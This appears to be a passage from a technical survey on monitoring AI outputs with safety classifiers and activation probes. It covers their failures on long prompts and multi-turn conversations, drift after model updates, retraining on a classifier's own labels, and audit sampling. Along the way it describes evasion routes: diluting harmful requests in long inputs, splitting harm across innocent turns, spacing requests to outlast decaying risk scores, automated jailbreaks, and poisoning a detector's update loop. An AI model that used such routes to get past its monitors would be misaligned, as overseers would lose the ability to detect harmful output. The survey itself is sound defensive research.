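Probes, which read the monitored model's activations, have a similar problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on requests surrounded by large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

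A basic linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful request barely affects the result in a long prompt. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but its weights still add up to 1, so the formula for attention heads also applies to it.

The researchers tried replacing the average with a maximum, so that each head of the probe uses only its highest-scoring token. For further tests, they selected a compromise that takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and then uses the highest average in the prompt. This is similar to the 16-token window of Anthropic's probe.

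| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, maximum in use but not in training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Probe trained with a maximum, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
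| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The paper attributes the attention probe's trouble with long prompts to false alarms, but these results show missed attacks and no false alarms. Some of the probes that used a maximum raised false alarms instead, probably because the researchers set their thresholds on short prompts, which give fewer chances of a high score.

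The two attention probes give the best evidence on whether unfamiliar inputs are to blame. They have the same design, but the one also trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks, while the other missed 87.9%. An attention probe can therefore handle dilution if it is trained on long inputs. Adding long prompts raised the cost of training 22-fold because their activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. The selected probe wasn't trained on long prompts and missed 3.0% of long attacks, only a handful more than the 1.3% because the test included at most a few hundred.

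These probes were not distilled, since cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks. But the failure comes from how a probe combines its scores, so a teacher's labels for short prompts wouldn't prevent it.

The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, probably in part because the training data included only 41 such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The linear probe with a moving average missed just 5% of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues found no design that was best on every test, and they say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They tested only users' inputs, so the results don't show how well the probes would catch a harmful reply.

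### Harm that no single message contains

Long conversations can also make harmful content more common. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a language model play a user who persistently pursued a harmful goal. Across three chat models and two goals, the share of replies that Llama Guard 4 judged safe fell from 85–100% for the first reply to 15–44% for the fifty-first. Llama Guard 4 loses most of its recall on long inputs, so it may have missed some unsafe late replies. The hostile history could also have led it to flag some harmless ones.

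If unsafe replies become more common while the guard misses a larger share of them, the two effects multiply. For example, if the share of unsafe replies rises from 5% to 50% and the guard's miss rate doubles from 30% to 60%, missed unsafe replies rise from 1.5% to 30% of all replies, a 20-fold increase. This happens even if the guard's verdicts have no effect on the conversation.

Some classifiers avoid long inputs by reading only the latest message. Such a classifier must give the same verdict whenever the same message appears, however it is trained. If every message in a harmful conversation also appears in some harmless one, the classifier can catch the harmful conversation only by also flagging a harmless one. For example, a user might ask about a person's employer, neighbourhood and daily routine in separate questions. Each question can be innocent, but the answers together could help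 someone find and follow that person. Splitting a long input into chunks has the same weakness when the harm is spread over several chunks.

A distilled classifier is misspecified if it sees only a single message while its teacher reads the whole conversation. If the teacher flags a given message in a share q of the contexts where it occurs, a student of any size that sees only the message must disagree with the teacher in at least a share q or 1 − q of those contexts, whichever is smaller.

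### Keeping track of risk across turns

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes a classifier for conversations in which no single turn reaches the threshold for concern. It tracks how far the topic has moved from the start, how much sensitive information the assistant has revealed about each person or organisation, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. A network with about 52,000 parameters combines these signals with others, such as reply length, and updates a risk score after every turn.

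The researchers trained the network on synthetic conversations with eight user turns, and matched each harmful one with a harmless one on a similar topic. Equal length was important because a classifier could otherwise learn to treat long conversations as dangerous. In CoSafe, an existing dataset, every gradually escalating conversation had three user turns and every comparison conversation had one, so counting turns separated them perfectly.

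The test on human-written attacks combined 750 escalating conversations from CoSafe with 222 harmless chats of the same length from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The measure was how often a harmful conversation scored higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network's result was 0.919, without any training on human-written conversations. Two guards that read the whole transcript were also tested. Llama Guard 3 1B reached 0.695 and Qwen3Guard 0.6B reached 0.997.

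The threshold transferred much less well than the ranking. The researchers had set it to catch 90% of harmful synthetic conversations, but it caught only 20.7% of the human-written ones, while flagging 1.8% of the harmless chats. Lowering it enough to catch 90% would have flagged 16.2% of the harmless chats. The harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart. Each conversation had only three user turns, so the results don't show how the network would perform in a long one.

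It also had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of attack. When trained on four of the five synthetic types and tested on the fifth, it scored 0.63 on average. It did worse than chance on forbidden instructions requested piece by piece (0.34) and sensitive information gathered bit by bit (0.42), the attacks for which a classifier most needs the conversation history.

### The cost of remembering

A classifier that uses information from earlier turns can also carry errors forward. In this study, the session score is the highest score at any turn so far, so one false alarm keeps a conversation flagged until it ends. If each turn of a harmless 200-turn session has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, an average of about 74 turns will be wrongly flagged. This is the same number as in the worst case for feedback, where the first error makes every later verdict wrong, but here it happens without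 any reaction from a user or an agent.

Giving older evidence less weight limits the damage from accumulated errors, but it also weakens early warning signs, so a patient user could avoid detection by leaving long gaps between the parts of a harmful request.

Alternatively, the classifier can reread the whole transcript and form a new verdict at every turn. An early false alarm then disappears if later messages make the user's purpose clear. However, dilution returns, and the total reading grows with the square of the session length. If each turn adds 100 words, a 200-turn session has a transcript of 20,000 words, but the classifier reads about two million words in total.

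Classifiers that combine recent messages with a short summary of the rest, like the phone guard with its running notes, avoid most of that reading. But an error in the summary can persist unless the operator has the classifier periodically rebuild the summary from the full transcript.

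## Change over months, and retraining on the classifier's own labels

A classifier often stays in use for months, and its error rate can rise over that time even if it does not rise within individual sessions. Operators usually respond by retraining the classifier. Because human labels are expensive, they often train the new version on the current version's labels, including its mistakes.

### Four kinds of change

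The inputs can change while everything else stays the same, which is the case that Piet and colleagues study with their jailbreak detector.

The correct labels can change too, usually because someone revises the policy. Successive releases of Llama Guard changed its list of hazards, so a classifier distilled from an older release would keep sorting prompts by the old list. Shire and Kim (2026) left those releases out of their main comparisons in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* because the list had changed.

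Third, the monitored model may change. A text classifier then receives replies in a different style, which is just another change in its inputs. This is a harder problem for a probe, because the same conversation now produces different activations.

Finally, the teacher can change or disappear. Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, is an example of both. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, point out that its developers retrain it frequently. When the researchers used a recent version to rescore the language models in HELM, a public benchmark, the models' ranking changed. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will shut it down after December 31, 2026, after which it can't supply new labels for students distilled from it.

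These changes affect a frozen student differently:

| What changes | Disagreement with the teacher | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Can change | Can change |
| Policy or correct labels | Stays the same if the teacher is frozen too | Can change |
| Monitored model, read by a probe | Can change, even on identical text | Can change |
| Teacher | Can change | Stays the same |

An operator who tracks only disagreement between student and teacher would miss a policy change and could mistake a teacher update for a decline in the student's performance.

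### What the distance between old and new traffic guarantees

Suppose that student and teacher are both frozen and that each always gives the same verdict on the same input. The inputs on which they disagree then form a fixed set, and the disagreement rate is the share of traffic that falls in it. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one set, so

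new disagreement rate ≤ old disagreement rate + total variation distance between old and new traffic.

The same argument gives a limit on the student's error rate if the correct labels don't change. In the running example, a distance of 0.01 allows the disagreement rate to rise from 0.5% to 1.5%, or from one disagreement per 200 decisions to three. A distance of 0.1 allows a rise to 10.5%, or 21 per 200.

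The bound is rarely useful because the distance is hard to measure and usually large. Two samples of long messages have almost no message in common even if they come from the same source, so a direct comparison would put the distance near 1. An operator can train a program to tell old messages from new ones, but its success gives only a lower limit on the distance, and the bound requires an upper limit. Ordinary, harmless changes can also make the distance large. If 30% of this month's messages mention a product that didn't exist last year, the distance is at least 0.3 and the bound is at least 30.5%, although both models may handle those messages well.

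Even when the distance is small, the bound can allow the student to fail on the inputs that matter. If a new attack makes up 0.1% of traffic and the rest is unchanged, the distance is at most 0.001 and the overall disagreement rate is at most 0.6%, even if the student misses every new attack.

A bound on ratios is sometimes tighter. If no input becomes more than M times as common as before, the disagreement rate can grow at most M-fold, so M = 3 gives a bound of 1.5% in the running example. But no finite M exists if some new inputs never occurred in the old traffic.

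An operator who still has the teacher can measure the disagreement rate directly by running the teacher on a random sample of new traffic, and so doesn't need either bound. This takes no human labels, but it can't reveal attacks that both models miss.

### Noise added to embeddings

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN'T BELIEVE IT'S NOT ROBUST*, simulated a change in the monitored model. They used language models from the Qwen family to turn 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. They scaled every embedding to length 1, trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on 7,000 of them, and then added noise to the test embeddings without retraining the classifier.

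The main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It fell from between 85% and 90% to about 50%, or chance. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had confidence above 0.8. Random noise pushes many scores across the boundary between the verdicts without concentrating them near it, so they still look confident. Average confidence is therefore a poor warning sign. Alarms that track the whole distribution of scores also have a limit. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) acknowledges that its tests measure how well an alarm detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

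The paper's formula for Gaussian noise implies that the noise that caused the collapse, σ = 0.02, was much larger than the paper's stated 2% of the embedding's length, or about 1° of rotation. The formula adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each of the embedding's d coordinates, so the total length of the noise is about σ√d. With d = 896, that is 0.60, or 60% of the embedding's length. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about arctan(0.60), or 31°.

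| σ | Length of the noise | Rotation | Reported effect on ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 0.02 | 1° | Not tested |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 17° | Falls by less than 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 31° | Close to chance |
| 0.028 | 0.84 | 40° | 49.75% |
| 0.10 | 2.99 | 72° | About 50–52% |

The paper's own signal-to-noise calculation is consistent with this, because it uses dσ² ≈ 0.36, which is 0.60 squared. But by that calculation, noise would flip a typical verdict only about 5% of the time, too rarely to explain a fall to chance. Part of the explanation may be that the classifier first divides each coordinate by its usual spread, which magnifies noise in coordinates that normally vary little.

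Sahoo and colleagues also tested a shift of length σ in one fixed direction. For this shift, σ = 0.02 does mean a rotation of about 1°. But adding the same vector to every embedding changes all the scores by nearly the same amount, which should barely change their ranking and therefore the ROC-AUC. They report that the ROC-AUC also fell to near chance under the largest shift of this kind, which is hard to reconcile with their formula.

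The experiment shows that a classifier can fail while remaining confident, but not that a 1° change is enough to break one or that real updates cause changes this large. The researchers warn that their noise may not resemble real updates, and they list the size of real drift as an open question.

### Probes after real updates

Independent noise moves each input in its own random direction. A real update changes how the model processes every input, so much of the change in scores can be common to all of them.

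Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze them and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision, hardly affected the probes. Their median ROC-AUC fell by 0.006 or less, and only 2% of cases lost 0.05 or more. After fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, 43% of cases lost at least 0.05. That figure rose to 54% when fine-tuning started from a quantized model. Probes for personal information degraded most, and those that predict refusals degraded least. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the model generally still contained the information in a different form.

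*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports a similar pattern. Standard probes on a model with 3 billion parameters lost roughly 8 to 10 points of ROC-AUC after the model was trained on refusals, and much less after it was only quantized. The probes still performed well above chance.

Shire and Kim found that a probe can become unusable even if it still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the monitored model with a later public version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons. In the worst case, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the ROC-AUC changed by only 0.0058. After an update from one instruction-tuned version of Mistral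 to the next, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in ROC-AUC.

This can happen when all scores shift together. If the scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1% of them, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations makes it flag 15%. If the scores of harmful inputs rise by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. In the later part of the study, changes in the average and spread of the harmless inputs' scores accounted for the new false-positive rate, to within a factor of 1.5, in about 90% of 63 comparisons.

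Fine-tuning the monitored model on safety data can raise its probe's false positive rate more than other fine-tuning does. In a separate test on Mistral 7B, 25 steps on a safety dataset raised the rate at the worst-affected layer to 21 times the target, while 25 steps on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target.

None of these probes was distilled, but a student that reads another model's activations faces the same problem wherever its labels came from.

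### Ten months of jailbreaks

JailbreaksOverTime, Piet and colleagues' dataset from 2023, contains 3,900 jailbreaks. About 3,000 of them come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site and found 76 usable templates.

For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks. Half the time, on average, they chose a template with probability proportional to its votes, to imitate novices who use whatever is well known. Otherwise, they chose with probability proportional to how fast its votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. They filled each template with a different harmful request. The other 900 jailbreaks are mostly templates from online forums, which they checked by hand, and the harmless prompts are from WildChat.

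The detector, a language model with 3 billion parameters, learned from human labels for the first month. The study's two best-known pairs of figures describe different comparisons:

- The rise in false negatives from 0.2% to 5.5% follows one frozen detector over time. The 5.5% is its rate in the last month, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts.
- The fall from 4% to 0.3% compares two detectors over the whole test period, at the same false-positive rate. The frozen detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks on average, and the one retrained every week on its own labels missed 0.3%.

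The 4% is therefore an average over the decline, and self-training did not start from a detector that had already deteriorated. Over ten repetitions, the frozen detector's result had a margin of about two percentage points, while the retrained detector's varied by less than a tenth of a point. Weekly retraining with correct labels for every prompt also gave 0.3%, so the detector's own labels were as good for retraining as human ones. However, keeping false positives at exactly 0.1% requires knowing which prompts are harmless, and this information wouldn't be available for new traffic in deployment.

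Two features of the experiment probably helped. The detector retrained on all the data so far, including the human-labelled first month, so it never trained only on recent labels, which could contain mistakes. Most of the jailbreaks also came from a few templates, so many new prompts were familiar attacks containing a different request.

Self-training did much worse in other settings. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at a higher false-positive rate, 1%:

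| Detector and training | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model, one month of human labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Same, but keeping only the most uncertain half of the data | 2.0% | 2.2% | Not reported |
| Same model, one week of human labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Same model, one week of human labels, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
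| TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Large model frozen, with only a small output layer trained | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

In four of the six rows, retraining on the detector's own labels was worse than not retraining. Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences may be noise. The comparison also depends on the threshold. With one week of human labels and a false-positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training cut misses from 4.5% to 2.7%.

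The last two rows matter most for distilled classifiers. Both small detectors missed almost nothing when they had correct labels, so they had enough capacity for the task. But their own labels were too unreliable to keep them up to date. Labels from a larger teacher might have closed much of the gap, though Piet and colleagues didn't test this.

### Wholly new attacks

The researchers also tested the self-trained detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that never appear in the dataset. Both search for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The detector caught 9% of 1,600 AutoDAN prompts and 12% of 1,200 GCG prompts. If the operator had used the detector's labels for the next round of training, the rest would have entered the training set as harmless text.

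Retraining on the classifier's own labels can then add errors, because a student that can't distinguish similar prompts gives them all the majority label. The current version would label only 12% of the GCG prompts "unsafe", so the next version might pass all of them. Retraining helps with a familiar attack that the current version usually catches, because the majority label is then "unsafe".

To detect new attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests a prompt's effect on the model instead of its wording. If a prompt leads to a harmful reply, the system removes the harmful request from it, inserts ten others in turn, and checks whether the model complies. It flags the prompt if the replies cover at least five kinds of harm. The system caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the GCG prompts. It was less accurate than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks, missing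 4.1% of the jailbreaks in the main dataset that had produced harmful replies, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could send prompts designed to get wrong labels and so corrupt the next version. According to Shire and Kim, earlier work has demonstrated this kind of poisoning against the update loop of jailbreak detectors.

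### An error that can double at each round

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, asked when a classifier can adapt to changing data without new human labels. In their method, gradual self-training, the current classifier labels the next period's data, and a new classifier learns from those labels alone. The new classifier then labels the data from the period after that, and the process repeats.

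They measure performance by a loss that is 1 for a wrong verdict, 0 for a right verdict that is safely clear of the boundary, and in between for a right verdict close to it. The average loss is never lower than the error rate. Their bound assumes that:

- the classifier is linear, and its score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input
- each example moves by at most Δ between periods, and LΔ is less than 1, so an example that was safely clear of the boundary can't cross it in one step
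- some classifier of this kind has a low loss, at most a, in every period
- the share of harmful examples stays the same.

The proof for one round has three steps:

1. If the current classifier mislabels an example after the shift, that example was already wrong or close to the boundary before it, with a loss of at least 1 − LΔ. The share of wrong labels is therefore at most the old loss divided by 1 − LΔ.
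2. The best available classifier has a loss of at most a on the correct labels. Wrong labels can add at most their own share to this.
3. The new classifier fits the training labels at least as well as that one does. But if we score it against the correct labels instead, its loss can rise by the share of wrong labels a second time.

Together, these steps give

new loss ≤ 2 × old loss / (1 − LΔ) + a + sampling error.

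The bound always multiplies the old loss by a factor of at least 2. With a starting loss of 0.5%, unlimited data and almost no shift, the multi-round bound exceeds 100% at the seventh round. If each shift is half the safe distance (LΔ = 0.5), the factor is 4 and the bound exceeds 100% at the third round.

Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss actually doubles every two rounds, up to 50%, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Starting from 0.5%, the loss reaches 50% in at most 16 rounds, or less than four months of weekly retraining. If the data don't change, the loss can grow only in proportion to the number of rounds. After 52 rounds, it is at most 53 times the starting loss, or 26.5%.

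Under stronger assumptions, errors don't accumulate. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, the distributions shift slowly enough, and the first classifier is close to the best possible, self-training with unlimited data finds the best classifier in every period.

Gradual self-training also worked well in their experiments. A classifier trained to label yearbook photographs by gender, using pictures taken between 1905 and 1935, was 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the late photographs raised accuracy to 77%, and self-training through the years in order raised it to 84%. On images of handwritten digits that gradually rotated by up to 60°, gradual self-training raised accuracy from 32% to 88%.

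In the rotating-digits experiment, accuracy was 84% when the classifier learned from hard labels and 44% when it learned from soft labels. A classifier that learns from its own scores can minimise its loss by staying the same, so training does little to adapt it. Soft labels can help a student copy a teacher, but they are less suitable when the new version is meant to improve on the old one.

One experiment helps explain why new jailbreaks are difficult. The researchers replaced 5% of the upright digits with strongly rotated ones at each step, instead of rotating all the digits a little at a time. The total variation distance between successive steps was small, but gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as adapting in one jump, because the rotated digits were as unlike the upright ones at the first step as at the last. A new type of jailbreak that slowly becomes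 popular changes traffic in the same way. Self-training works better when each new attack resembles an older one, as most did in JailbreaksOverTime.

### A bound that adds instead of multiplying

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, showed that errors can add up much more slowly. With n examples in each of T rounds and an average shift of Δ, their bound has the form

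final loss ≤ starting loss + O(TΔ + T/√n) + smaller terms,

where O(…) hides constants. The shift is now a Wasserstein distance, which can be the average distance that examples must move, so a few examples that move a long way don't ruin the bound.

In the analysis, the improvement comes from training the new classifier to copy the old classifier's numerical output. The old classifier is itself one of the classifiers that training can select, so an almost exact copy is possible, and each round adds only the effect of the shift and a sampling error.

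The proof requires both the classifier's output and the loss to be Lipschitz. Thresholded verdicts are not Lipschitz, for the same reasons the geometric bound failed, so the result bounds the loss on scores, not the share of wrong verdicts. The result also doesn't show that retraining is worthwhile, because under the same assumptions the final loss of a classifier that never retrains is at most its starting loss plus a multiple of TΔ, with no term for sampling error.

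The two bounds are consistent because TΔ is multiplied by a constant that includes the classifier's steepness, L. If each shift uses up half the safe distance, as in the example above, this term can add 50 percentage points per round. The later bound is useful only when the shifts are much smaller than that.

Wang and colleagues also consider how many rounds of retraining to use. Each extra round adds sampling error, but too few rounds leave large jumps between periods. In their experiments, the final error first fell and then rose as the number of rounds grew. Suppose an operator collects a million unlabelled inputs in a year and divides them equally between rounds. Ignoring constants, the total sampling error is T/√n, where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of inputs per round. This is 0.04 for monthly retraining and 0.37 for weekly retraining. Frequent retraining adds less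 error if the operator keeps all earlier data. Piet and colleagues did this and found weekly retraining at least as good as monthly.

*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) recommends choosing intermediate data that lie along the shortest path from the old data to the new. Operators of safety classifiers can't do this with live traffic, since attackers decide how their methods change.

### Students that label data for later students

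Once a student labels data for its successor, it becomes the successor's teacher, so the usual bound (teacher's error rate plus disagreement rate) applies at every step. Adding the total variation bound for changing traffic gives

error of new version ≤ error of old version + total variation distance + disagreement between the two versions.

This holds for verdicts and doesn't require smoothness, but the correct labels must not change, and the disagreement rate must be measured on the new traffic. The error grows additively as long as each version closely matches the one before. It can grow faster if each new version fits the previous one's labels less well, because the disagreement rate then rises. Kumar and colleagues' worst case allows for this faster growth.

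Suppose an original teacher trains the first student, each student trains the next, and every student disagrees with its own teacher on 0.5% of inputs. Without any drift, the twelfth student could disagree with the original teacher on up to 6% of inputs, or 12 decisions in a session of 200. If each round flipped a random 0.5% of verdicts, the figure would be 5.7%, because some later flips would undo earlier ones. The figure would be much lower if the students kept disagreeing on the same difficult inputs.

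If the original teacher instead labels new traffic for every student, and each student copies it equally well, the disagreement rate stays at 0.5% however many versions there are. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives some support for using a fixed source of labels, although it studied models that solve maths problems. Training on the evolving model's own answers tended to collapse, because it rewarded the model for agreeing with itself even when it was wrong. Training on answers from a fixed earlier version stayed stable, with comparable performance.

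A fixed teacher can become outdated as traffic changes. In the yearbook experiment, training on the original classifier's labels for the late photographs gave 77% accuracy, while a chain of classifiers reached 84%. For a safety classifier, the better arrangement depends on whether the large teacher recognises new attacks better than the latest student does. If it doesn't, its labels will be consistent but increasingly wrong.

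A long chain can also lose information that was correct. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analysed this for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a verdict. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later one learns only from its predecessor's predictions on fresh inputs. Early rounds remove noise, but later ones also remove real patterns, so the error often falls at first and then rises. In their simplest case, the share of a pattern that survives t rounds is

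[s/(s + τ)]^(t+1),

where s measures how strongly the inputs vary along the pattern, and τ is the ratio of parameters to training examples, minus 1. With twice as many parameters as examples, τ is 1. After ten rounds, the model keeps 65% of a strong pattern (s = 25) but only about 1% of a weak one (s = 2). A rare type of harm may be a weak pattern in this sense, in which case a chain of students would forget it early. If there are at least as many examples as parameters, this model forgets nothing, because each student can copy its predecessor exactly.

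*Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (2025) derives an upper bound on the gap between training error and true error, and this bound grows with the number of self-labelled examples. In its example on water pipe failures, guaranteeing a gap below 0.2 allows at most 153 self-labelled pipes. A safety classifier can label that many inputs in seconds, so an operator can't rely on such a bound and has to test each new version. The procedure in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), for instance, accepts an update only if it performs almost as well on held-out labelled traffic as the classifier did before the drift.

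## Detecting and correcting a growing error rate

To track the disagreement rate in deployment, an operator can run the teacher on a random sample of the inputs that the student has already judged. If the true rate is ε, estimating it to within h with 95% confidence takes about

n = 1.96² × ε(1 − ε)/h²

inputs. For a rate of 0.5% and a margin of 0.25 percentage points, that is about 3,060 inputs, of which about 15 will be disagreements. Detecting a change takes more. For an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 0.5% to 1%, the operator needs about 4,700 inputs from before the rise and as many from after it. The formula also assumes independent inputs, so the operator should draw them from many different sessions in case disagreements cluster.

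Human reviewers can then label the 15 or so disagreements. Exactly one model is right in each case, so these few labels give a rough estimate of the difference in accuracy between the student and its teacher.

### Finding rare harmful inputs

If one input in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,060 contains 0.3 harmful inputs on average and has a 74% chance of containing none. By the 3/n rule, showing that the student disagrees on fewer than 0.5% of harmful inputs takes 600 harmful inputs, and finding that many requires sampling about 6 million inputs at random. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that estimating the frequency of a one-in-100,000 event in a language model may take about a million random samples.

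Stratified sampling needs fewer. The operator divides the inputs into groups, audits a different share of each, and weights each group's result by its share of traffic. The student's score is a natural basis for the groups. In this invented example, a million inputs include 100 harmful ones:

| Student's score | Inputs | Harmful inputs | Inputs audited | Harmful inputs expected in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
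| Above 0.5 (flagged) | 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 60 |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 10,000 | 30 | 1,030 | 3.1 |
| Below 0.05 | 989,000 | 10 | 1,030 | 0.01 |

The audit now contains about 63 harmful inputs instead of 0.3, but the student had already flagged 60 of them, so only about three are misses. The audit will almost certainly contain none of the ten harmful inputs that the student confidently passed. Finding no harmful inputs among 1,030 low-scoring ones shows only that they make up less than about 0.29% of the low-scoring group, which could still contain up to about 2,900 of them.

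Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a version without fixed groups. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used it daily for more than a year. Each item's chance of entering the sample is proportional to

C × (s^γ + c),

where C is the number of times users saw the item and s is a safety model's score. The exponent γ sets how strongly the sample favours high scores, and the small constant c gives every item some chance of selection. The estimate then divides each item's contribution by its selection probability, so an item with ten times the chance of selection counts a tenth as much. In three policy areas, using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample 6 to 11 times for the same number of labels.

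Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, γ = 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the score, but γ = 4 made it 2.9 times as wide as γ = 1 did. With γ = 4, an item that scores 0.9 is about 4 million times as likely to be sampled as one that scores 0.02. If the low-scoring item is sampled and is harmful, it counts about 4 million times as much as the high-scoring one and dominates the estimate.

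An operator can choose the sample using the student's own score, even though the student is the model under suspicion, because the weights correct for the sampling however poor the score is. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score much worse at separating violating items from others, the estimate's bias stayed below 0.3% of its value, but the confidence interval widened by up to 63%. A different kind of classifier is more likely to draw attention to the student's confident misses.

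### Traffic that the teacher never sees

In a cascade where the student screens inputs for its teacher, the teacher already judges everything the student escalates. These verdicts require no extra teacher runs, but they reveal only the student's false alarms, since an input that the student wrongly passes never reaches the teacher.

Suppose a million inputs include 100 attacks, and the student escalates 5.5% of all inputs, including 90 of the attacks. Attackers then switch to a new method, and the student escalates only 45 of 100 attacks. The number of missed attacks has risen from 10 to 55, but the teacher's records show half as many attacks as before, as they would if attackers had been less active.

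The operator can find these misses only by auditing passed traffic. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the operator would need to audit a random sample of about 52,000 passed inputs. If the teacher checked a random 1% of passed traffic, its workload would rise by about 17%, and collecting a sample of that size would take about 5.5 million inputs.

The flag rate has the same limitation. As Sandoval and Topcu point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, harmful content that the classifier misses counts as passed traffic and doesn't change the number of blocks.

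### Errors that both models make

An audit by the teacher misses inputs on which student and teacher are both wrong, because the two agree. The audit measures their disagreement rate, a + b, where a is again the share of inputs on which only the student is wrong and b is the share on which only the teacher is wrong. The student's error rate is a + c, where c is the share on which both are wrong. If both models misclassify a new attack, c rises but the audit result stays the same.

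Only labels from another source, such as human reviewers, can reveal c. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few correct labels with many from a model. With the teacher as the labelling model, the estimate in its simplest form is

error rate ≈ disagreement rate in the large sample + (student's error rate − disagreement rate) in the human-labelled sample.

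Suppose the teacher and student disagree on 0.5% of 100,000 inputs. Reviewers label another 3,000 inputs, on which the student is wrong 1.5% of the time and disagrees with the teacher 0.6% of the time. The estimated error rate is then 0.5% + (1.5% − 0.6%) = 1.4%. This estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the teacher is.

The more accurate the teacher is, the more human labels this saves. An input contributes to the correction in brackets only if the teacher is wrong about it, so a small human-labelled sample is enough when the teacher is very accurate. But if the student inherited most of its errors from the teacher, the teacher is wrong about as often as the student, and its labels save almost no human work.

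The labeller's mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. If a share θ of inputs is harmful, and the labeller catches a share r of these and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the measured share is

rθ + f(1 − θ).

Dobi and colleagues give the example of θ = 0.1%, r = 90% and f = 0.1%. The measured share is then 0.19%, almost double the true share. To correct it, the operator can subtract f from the measured share and divide the result by r − f, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The correction requires a precise value of f. If the operator used 0.1% when the true f was 0.15%, the corrected share would be too high by about half.

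### Alarms that need no labels

Labels arrive slowly, but a classifier's scores are available immediately. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Jun Wen Leong tested whether a change in those scores could serve as an alarm. His monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set from before the change. For every score x, it computes the share of scores at or below x in each set, then takes the largest difference between the two shares, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. The monitor raises an alarm when the KS statistic exceeds a threshold that Leong set using streams without any change.

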